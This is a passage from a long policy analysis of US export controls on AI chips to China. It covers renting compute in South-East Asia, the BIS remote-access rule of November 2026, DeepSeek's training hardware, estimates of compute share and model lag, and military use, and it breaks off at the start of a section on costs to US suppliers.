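No published estimate separates chips that subsidiaries bought from chips that Chinese companies rented. The closest is a remark by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance directly. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so three gigawatts could power about 2 million H100s.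 That is an upper limit, since much of the capacity serves other customers or holds ordinary servers.

A Chinese company can also build a data centre or use all of its capacity without owning the chips in it. If a Malaysian company buys the chips and a Chinese company uses all of them, this is legally a rental, but it gives the Chinese company nearly everything a purchase would.

### Rented computing

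BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power falls outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

After 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). These chips could have gone to rented computing, smuggling or ordinary local use. Sales figures by country can also mislead. Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 but sent less than 2% of its shipments there.

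The main published figure for rented computing comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts remote access at up to a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports these shares from Nikkei Asia without describing the method. At those shares, China would have one rented chip for every three inside the country at the end of 2026, and one for every two a year later. If the stock in China doubled during 2027, the rented stock would have to triple to reach a third of the total.

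Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies install all of them at home and get a quarter of their computing power through remote access, they would be using at least about 290,000 H100-equivalents abroad. The real number would be higher, because China also has older Ascend and Nvidia chips. On these figures, renting now gives Chinese developers more computing power than the H200 programme did, and probably more than smuggling does.

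Some analysts would rather see chips rented than sold, because the provider keeps the hardware and can cut customers off. But a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips the developer owns, and the developer keeps the model when the lease ends. Washington's ability to cut off a customer is therefore more effective against companies that run models for the public every day than against those that need chips only for a few months of training.

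### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to limit how much computing power could build up in third countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send chips in the stricter tier, 3A090.a, to any country. Licences were easier to get for some countries than for others.

- **Tier 1** was 18 close partners of the United States, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies based there could buy chips without caps.
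- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and Poland. BIS would generally approve sales up to a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s.
- **Tier 3** was Macau and the D:5 countries, where BIS presumed denial.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. A customer in a Tier 2 country could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that larger data-centre operators from the closest partner countries could apply for a single authorisation to build around the world, while others could apply for approval in a particular country, with a limit on cumulative TPP. Operators with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

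The rule also controlled model weights, the parameters that training produces. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foreign direct product rule extended it to weights produced abroad on American chips. A data centre in Malaysia that trained such a model for a Chinese company would have needed a licence to hand over the weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, however, so this part of the rule might not have applied to them.

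BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and two days earlier Kessler told his enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS objected that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to the second tier.

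BIS published guidance on renting the same day. According to Mondaq, it treated supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, and foreign companies that did such training could be added to the Entity List. The guidance did not forbid ordinary commercial renting, so for the next 18 months exporters had a reason to ask questions about it but no general duty to get a licence.

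### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced chips on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. The dangers BIS cites include faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

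An exporter now needs a licence to send AI chips, or computers containing them, to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough, and by the same method 86 of its new Rubin chips are enough. The limit therefore gets stricter with each generation of hardware, as the limits in 3A090 do.

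The limit is low for training a leading model. At full rated speed, 758 H100s would take more than four years to do 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. At 40% of that speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve, they would take more than ten. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, which 758 H800s could supply in about five months. A Chinese developer can therefore still lawfully rent enough chips to train a model that would have been good two years ago, though probably not a leading one of 2027.

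BIS adds up the computing power that Chinese companies get across "linked data centres", which are sites that share work and operate as one system, even if they are connected only digitally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with many sites to assess whether BIS may count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. The rule does not limit the total a Chinese company rents from unconnected providers. Chips scattered across such providers are of little use for training a large model but adequate for running a finished one.

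BIS also says that some rentals already needed a licence, because it reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" broadly. Holland & Knight explain that, under this reading, a chip is for a Chinese company if the company is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. A data centre can exceed one limit but not the other, as these invented examples show.

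| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP rented | Above 12 million? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 79.2 million | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |

Only the data centre with 2,000 chips avoids both controls. In the last row, a large provider needs a licence because of a customer that uses 5% of its chips. Before November, the provider would probably have had no reason to apply for one.

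BIS will review applications under the new limit case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies to selling a Chinese company the same chips. Legal 500 notes that the agency has not said what factors it will consider. BIS could therefore approve nearly all commercial renting or hardly any.

### What sellers and data centres have to check

To show that it did not know about a prohibited use, a chip seller must get details of how the data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. BIS also counts indirect access. Holland & Knight's example is a data centre that rents chips to a customer from an unrestricted country, and the customer then trains models for a Chinese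 company.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. This applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. WilmerHale finds no exception for American companies' foreign data centres.

Data centres that were already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, that is, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". It is not yet clear what happens to a data centre that has applied but is still waiting for an answer on that date.

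BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The agency considers them less of a security threat. The exemption should help companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It covers only systems that do nothing else, which excludes any that generate new content. The same chips can do both jobs, so BIS has to trust the provider's account of what its customer runs or find a way to check it.

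The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips are not exported, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company refused computing power in Malaysia could therefore, in principle, rent it in Virginia. This is a large gap if the aim is to deny China computing power, but welcome if the aim is mainly to keep the chips and revenue under American control.

### Five countries and the Emirates

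Exporters now also need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present a higher risk of diversion. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS will judge applications case by case and consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates with American investigators. The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list.

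Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent don't need this licence, but their suppliers must report every month what they shipped, how much and to whom. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which resembles the Diffusion Rule's preference for trusted operators. But if the American company rents more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers, it also needs a licence.

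BIS treats the United Arab Emirates more leniently. Sellers need a licence for most chips going there, but the agency presumes approval, and it has listed some buyers that need no licence. Legal 500 attributes this treatment to changes BIS made in July 2026. The limit on rented computing applies in the Emirates as it does in all other foreign countries.

BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from their countries or downgrade their export-control status. Malaysia has already moved in the direction Washington wants. Its trade minister said in November that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

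The Diffusion Rule's national cap works even if nobody knows who rents the chips, because it limits the total, but it also limits friendly countries' own companies. The November rule spares most customers with no link to China, but it works only if sellers and data centres identify the Chinese customers.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's claim that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals is hard to reconcile with its record. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS treated renting as outside the regulations, and in its May 2025 guidance it warned only about weapons and military uses. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing. The law firm WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law and will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends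 in early January 2027.

BIS has a better case for the new limit than for its reading of the old rule. The 2018 act lets BIS control transfers within a foreign country, which it defines to include changes in an item's end use. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers has arguably changed the use of its chips even though they haven't moved. But a customer who rents time on a chip never possesses it, and the act was written to control goods, software and technology, none of which the customer receives.

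A court may not rule on this soon, because the act exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. The question is more likely to reach a court if BIS fines a data centre company and the company fights the penalty. Until then, a company that relied on the earlier opinions has to choose between reporting itself for something it thought was lawful and waiting to see whether BIS finds out.

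### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from renting. American officials suspect it of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its own checks had found no sign of diversion. Sending the chips to China would have been illegal, but keeping them in South-East Asia for Chinese customers to use remotely may have been legal at the time, unless BIS's reading of the 2023 rule holds up. An inspection could confirm that the chips were still in South-East Asia, but not whether Chinese customers were using them remotely.

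The company also became a point of dispute between the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Singh reports that Lutnick faced criticism over Commerce's decision not to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Commerce can list a company on reasonable grounds for concern, without a conviction, so it could have acted earlier, but an ongoing investigation is also a legitimate reason to wait. The November listing met the critics' demand but did not show why Commerce had waited.

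BIS (2026) announced the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own regulation. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS, which must decide the licence applications, may be less committed to the rule than the officials who wrote it.

### Tracking chips, and the people to do it

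The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require export-controlled AI chips to have some way to verify their location. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

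Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software that could locate its chips. Requiring such software by law would help against smuggling and resale by licensed buyers, but not against renting, because rented chips are where their owners say they are. It would also give Beijing another reason to discourage purchases, as talk of back doors did with the H20.

The November rule adds to the work of an enforcement staff that Kessler had already asked Congress to more than double. The agency must now review licences for five more countries, read the monthly reports and judge whether data centres have honestly described their customers. So far it has shifted much of the checking to the companies. But Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS article, that the Commerce Department has been stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That approach works better for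 a simple rule than for one that depends on every seller interpreting "linked data centres" in the same way.

### What would show whether the new rule works

The first useful data should arrive in February 2027. BIS could publish the total TPP requested and the share it approved without naming applicants. If the Institute for Progress's estimate is roughly right, data centres above the limit are renting several hundred thousand H100-equivalents to Chinese companies, and their licence applications should cover about that many. If the applications cover only a few thousand chips, either the estimate was far too high or most data centres are ignoring the deadline. A separate estimate, based for example on the annual accounts of South-East Asian cloud companies, could help show which.

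Inspectors could use Malaysia's disclosures to check for smuggling by comparing each site's chip imports with its power use. Running 10,000 H100s takes about 14 megawatts, so a site that has imported that many and draws 3 megawatts is not using most of them. The unused chips may be idle, waiting for power, or somewhere else, so inspectors would know to check that site. The comparison needs figures for each site because a national total would hide one missing shipment among hundreds of legitimate ones.

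Rental prices are quicker to collect. If the rule reduces what Chinese companies can rent abroad, they should bid up the price of renting Nvidia chips inside China, while the price for other customers in Malaysia or Singapore should fall. If both prices stay the same, the rule has probably changed little. Beijing could make the comparison harder to interpret by releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would lower prices on the mainland regardless of the rule's effect on renting abroad.

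A fall in renting would not mean the controls were working if the same customers had turned to smugglers or to American data centres. BIS would need to track all three, but it has not published regular figures for any of them.

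## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Export controls directly affect how much computing power a country can obtain. Computing power affects how good the country's best models are and how many people can use AI, but so do money, talent and access to other companies' models. Evidence about one of these outcomes is therefore a poor guide to the others. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet its best models trail American ones by only months, and many foreign companies use them.

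### Computing power

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI relied on customs records, which work for this purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China received about 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

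The American share of new computing power was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, about 3% of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies would have owned about 1.1 million legally and 1.8 million, or 8%, with smuggled chips included. At the top of the smuggling range, most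 of the computing power in China's total would have been smuggled.

Estimates for late 2026 are higher, partly because they include rented chips. The Institute for Progress expects China to have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on a trading-news site. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the rented chips at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million.

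| Source | What it counts | China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% of the world's stock |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to mid-2026 | New AI chips located in China, weighted by computing power | About 10% of new supply |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | All AI chips China can use, including rented ones | 4.6 million H100-equivalents |
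| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | All AI chips China can use, including rented ones | About 6 million H100-equivalents (implied) |

Chinese sources sometimes give much larger shares. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in September 2026 that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures cover all computing capacity, including ordinary servers, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's. Outsiders can also miss Chinese data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because China publishes little about them.

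Totals also don't show how the chips are spread out, which matters because a training run needs many of them in one system. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public documents that the campus has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

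The controls explain only part of the gap, because American companies also spend far more. Brookings attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

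China's largest companies, however, have tried to buy far more chips than they can get. ChinaTalk reports that, according to a House disclosure in November 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. At $20,000 to $37,500 a chip, the price range used earlier, the order would have cost $22 billion to $42 billion. The controls clearly limited these two companies more than money did. Start-ups might have lagged anyway for lack of money, but many of them rent computing power from the large companies, so the shortage affects them too.

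### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Institute for Progress puts the current lag at about six and a half months, according to Heffernan.

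This measure covers only released models and tests that somebody has run, so it misses any better model that a company keeps to itself. It can also overstate the abilities of models trained for well-known tests. It leaves out what a model costs to run and how many people its developer can serve.

Another measure, the Arena leaderboard, is based on which of two unnamed models' answers users prefer. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so the 2.7% gap that Heffernan and others cite means little. If Arena uses the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. In February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind, the figure would have been about 51%. Arena mostly reflects everyday requests, many of which both models handle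 well, so it is a poor guide to performance on the hardest tasks.

The gap looks larger on cyber tasks, which test whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. In an assessment they called preliminary, the UK AI Security Institute and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest American models. The assessment covers only one model and one skill, but Anthropic cited that skill when it argued that a short lead has military value.

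Amodei predicted in January 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese AI would grow as American companies moved to larger clusters. American computing power has grown as he expected, but by autumn 2026 the gap was about the same as its average since 2023. That counts against the prediction, although Chinese companies had also found ways to use the larger generation of chips.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the most cited case on both sides of the argument. It belongs to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the October 2022 rules. In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers could need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs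 and their use of data were each about half as efficient.

Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which competed with the best American models of the time. Its technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links, using 2.788 million chip-hours over about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made headlines.

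DeepSeek saved computing power in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. To make up for the slow links between chips, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage data transfers. Earlier that year, Meta had used about 30.8 million H100 chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

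The $5.576 million covers only V3's final training. It excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's report, as well as salaries and the purchase of the chips. At $20,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $41 million. If DeepSeek had the 50,000 chips that Amodei cited, training V3 used less than 1% of their annual capacity. DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that caused a fall in technology shares in January 2025, on top of V3 for less than $300,000, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

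DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, was weak. It is much less useful for judging the 2023 rule, which restricted the H800, because V3 appeared only 14 months later.

The hardware used to train V4, DeepSeek's main model of 2026, is disputed. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, a claim Nvidia called far-fetched. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. Neither the official nor The Information's sources published evidence that outsiders could check.

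In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwells, as Singh reports. According to ChinaTalk, he found a "fingerprint" of the chips in six models. Such a trace is possible in principle, because Blackwells directly support some number formats that older Nvidia chips don't, and a model's published files show which formats its developers used. But it would show only the type of chip, not its location, which determines whether anyone broke the law. Blackwells in China must have been smuggled, whereas renting them in Malaysia was lawful in most cases before November.

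In July, American officials had made a similar accusation against Moonshot, claiming that it had used restricted chips in third countries and copied from American models. China's embassy in Washington called the charges entirely unfounded, Heffernan reports. But at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese practitioners said that training leading models still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware, which they accessed through foreign partners, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. One called Huawei's chips "less than H100".

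Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 and aims to finish it in 2027. Training mainly on that chip would make V5 a far better test of Chinese hardware than V3 or V4.

### Why the lag is short

Several reasons for China's short lag have little to do with whether the chip rules work as written. Chinese developers trained on chips they bought before the rules applied. They also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced training is abroad, and that this third is about as much as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American models.

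The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, and that this should give it a lead of about 13 months on Epoch AI's index. The actual lead is half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

A rough calculation supports the 13-month figure. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If better methods also triple what each unit of computing power achieves each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, effective computing power grows about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would reach any given level about 13 months after the leader.

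On the same assumptions, halving China's training power would lengthen the lag by only about three months. The measured lag has ranged from four to 14 months, so a change of that size would be hard to detect. The lag could therefore look stable even if the controls had halved China's training power.

The calculation also poses a problem for supporters of denial. A 12-month lead requires about 12 times as much training power as the rival has, and a 24-month lead about 150 times as much. If distillation recovers half of any lead, keeping a 12-month lead takes the 150-fold advantage of a 24-month one. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months therefore depends at least as much on stopping distillation as on stopping chips, and Anthropic asks the government to do both in its paper on 2028. Supporters can object that the calculation assumes Chinese developers get better methods as quickly as American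 ones. If finding such methods takes computing power, as Anthropic argues, each halving of China's computing power sets it back more than three months.

The effect of the controls is also hard to see because it is delayed. A company has to receive chips, install them, train a model and prepare it for release, which took DeepSeek at least 14 months with its H800s. Models released in late 2026 mostly reflect what their developers could buy or rent in 2025. The November rule on rented computing can hardly affect models released before 2027.

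### Use at home and abroad

Running models for millions of people takes computing power for as long as they use them, so a shortage should limit use before it affects model quality. There are signs of such a shortage. After Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot neared the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscribers while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, though low prices and weak demand for paid software in China probably explain part of the difference.

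ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies' use of AI through paid interfaces is about 40% of the American level, but warns that neither Chinese nor Western companies disclose much about this. If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese companies use AI far more than China's share of chips would suggest, perhaps because they run smaller and cheaper models.

Chinese demand for AI computing may soon outgrow the supply of chips. The research institute of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, expects Chinese AI use to reach 100 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030, Li reports. The 2026 figure is about 3.2 billion tokens a second. If an H100 handled 3,000 tokens a second, an invented but plausible rate, meeting that demand would take about a million H100s in 2026 and 370 million in 2030. Efficiency has improved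 quickly, and the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, according to a Stanford figure that Jin and colleagues cite. Without similar efficiency gains, China could not meet the 2030 demand with the chips it is likely to have.

Chinese models have spread abroad despite the shortage, because many of their developers publish the weights. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that his company "relies heavily" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American scientists use Chinese open models at similar rates, but American patents almost never mention them. Jin's team thinks that lawyers and procurement rules keep the models' names out of patents, so the models may be more common in American business than the patents suggest.

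A foreign company that downloads Qwen usually runs it on its own computers or a local cloud provider's, often with Nvidia chips, so this use takes none of China's computing power. Publishing the weights may even be a way to cope with scarce computing power, because it wins users whom the developer could not serve itself. But the openness may not last. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the Chinese government's support for open models is not guaranteed to continue, and Asia Society cites public reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of China's advanced models.

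### The argument that the controls have failed

The best evidence that the controls failed is that China's best models did not fall further behind American ones even as the American share of new AI computing power rose from about 60% to 78%. If Washington wanted to keep those models far behind, four years of controls have not done it. This argument holds even if the controls affected China's chip supply.

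Some argue that scarcity made Chinese developers better. Hugging Face describes how Chinese laboratories turned to efficient designs and shared models once they could no longer rely on Nvidia. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, writes that the restrictions pushed developers towards efficient computing and larger user bases. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis in their published work on compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less computing power.

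But American companies also work hard on efficiency because it saves money, and Chinese start-ups with little capital would have had the same incentive without the controls. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so companies with more chips benefit too. Amodei made this point in reply to the same argument about DeepSeek.

Whether the controls have failed also depends on their aim. If Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead in technology meant a lead in models, the size of China's lag supports the charge of failure. If the aim was to limit how much AI China can run, the evidence suggests the controls have not failed, since Chinese companies cannot get the chips they ask for and one of the country's best start-ups had to turn customers away.

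### Estimates of what would have happened otherwise

Measuring the effect of the controls requires an estimate of what China would have had without them. ChinaTalk's model comes closest to providing one, for a single rule, the November 2026 limit on rented computing. It counts chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented chips, and estimates how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of computing power because of the rule. Every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's headline figure is a delay of six months.

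About half of the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty about how much the rule will stop in practice. The exemption for recommender systems could weaken it. DayOne, which runs the two largest data center sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS reads the exemption loosely, much of that customer's computing could continue.

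The six-month delay is in computing power, which ChinaTalk distinguishes from a delay in models. By the rough calculation above, if China lost all its rented chips, which provide a third of its computing power for advanced training, its models would be set back by about two months.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of the performance limits' effect. If China had received the same number of chips since 2022, but of the average quality that everyone else got, it would have about twice as much computing power, and its models might be three months closer. This estimate leaves out the extra chips Chinese companies would have bought without controls, which would make the total effect larger. It may also be too high, because they could not have spent all of that power on training.

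Jin and colleagues measured interest in open models, not their quality. No estimate here covers the combined effect of all the controls since 2022, so nobody can say with much confidence how large China's lag would be without them.

### Military use

BIS justifies the controls mainly by military uses of AI, but there is little public evidence about these uses. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the Chinese military's purchase records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia. Because these purchases came before the October 2022 rules, they show what the military wanted but not whether the controls stopped it from buying more.

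Later records show that small numbers of restricted chips still reached China. In January 2024 Reuters reported, based on public tenders, that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the ban, often only a handful at a time. In October 2025 it found patent applications in which researchers at universities with military ties described using A100s. Some of those chips may have entered China lawfully before the rules took effect. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new.

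A few chips are enough to run a good model. DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a server with eight H20s, which were legal in China until April 2025, has 768 gigabytes of memory. Any military unit with one such server can use V3, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Anthropic claims that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate drones. Such use involves no obvious breach of the chip rules, probably because the models can run on servers like this.

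The controls can therefore do little to keep existing Chinese models from the Chinese military. They can affect how good the next models are, and the military faces the same lag of months there as civilian users do. They can also affect how many tasks the military can give to AI at once. This would matter most in a war, when an army might want to run thousands of AI agents at the same time, but nobody outside the two governments has published an estimate of this effect.

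### What would separate the two readings

DeepSeek's V5 will be the first clear test of whether the controls are holding back Chinese AI. If DeepSeek trains it on Ascend 950s and releases it about seven months after an American model of the same quality, Chinese hardware will have proved good enough to keep up, and the case that the controls failed will be much stronger. If DeepSeek returns to Nvidia chips, or releases V5 more than 14 months behind, outside the range of past lags, that will show the chip shortage is holding back one of China's best laboratories.

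V5 alone could be misleading, because it might do well if DeepSeek trained it on an American model's answers, or badly if it has a design mistake. The hardware that Chinese developers choose is a broader measure. Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. If most leading Chinese models of 2028 use Chinese chips and the lag is still seven months, the controls will no longer be limiting model quality. If developers still depend on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, stricter enforcement could still slow them down.

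The lag is worth watching from late 2027, when models trained after the rule on rented computing begin to appear. It will probably change by only a few months, so outsiders will need more than test scores to measure the change. DeepSeek published the type of chip and the number of chip-hours it used to train V3. If it and its rivals did the same for their next models, researchers could see whether Chinese developers had less computing power than before, and how much of the loss better methods had offset.

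## What the controls cost, and how China has retaliated

The controls may have set Chinese AI back by only a few months, so it matters how much they hurt the United States. American companies have lost Chinese customers, and Beijing has retaliated by restricting minerals that American factories need.

### What suppliers lost

The best-known estimate comes from a study by Federal Reserve economists including Crosignani and Silva, first published in April 2024 and revised in February 2025. It measures how far share prices fell, beyond what the wider market would predict, at American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. Economists call the difference an abnormal return. A share that normally moves with the market but falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1% has an abnormal return of minus 3%.

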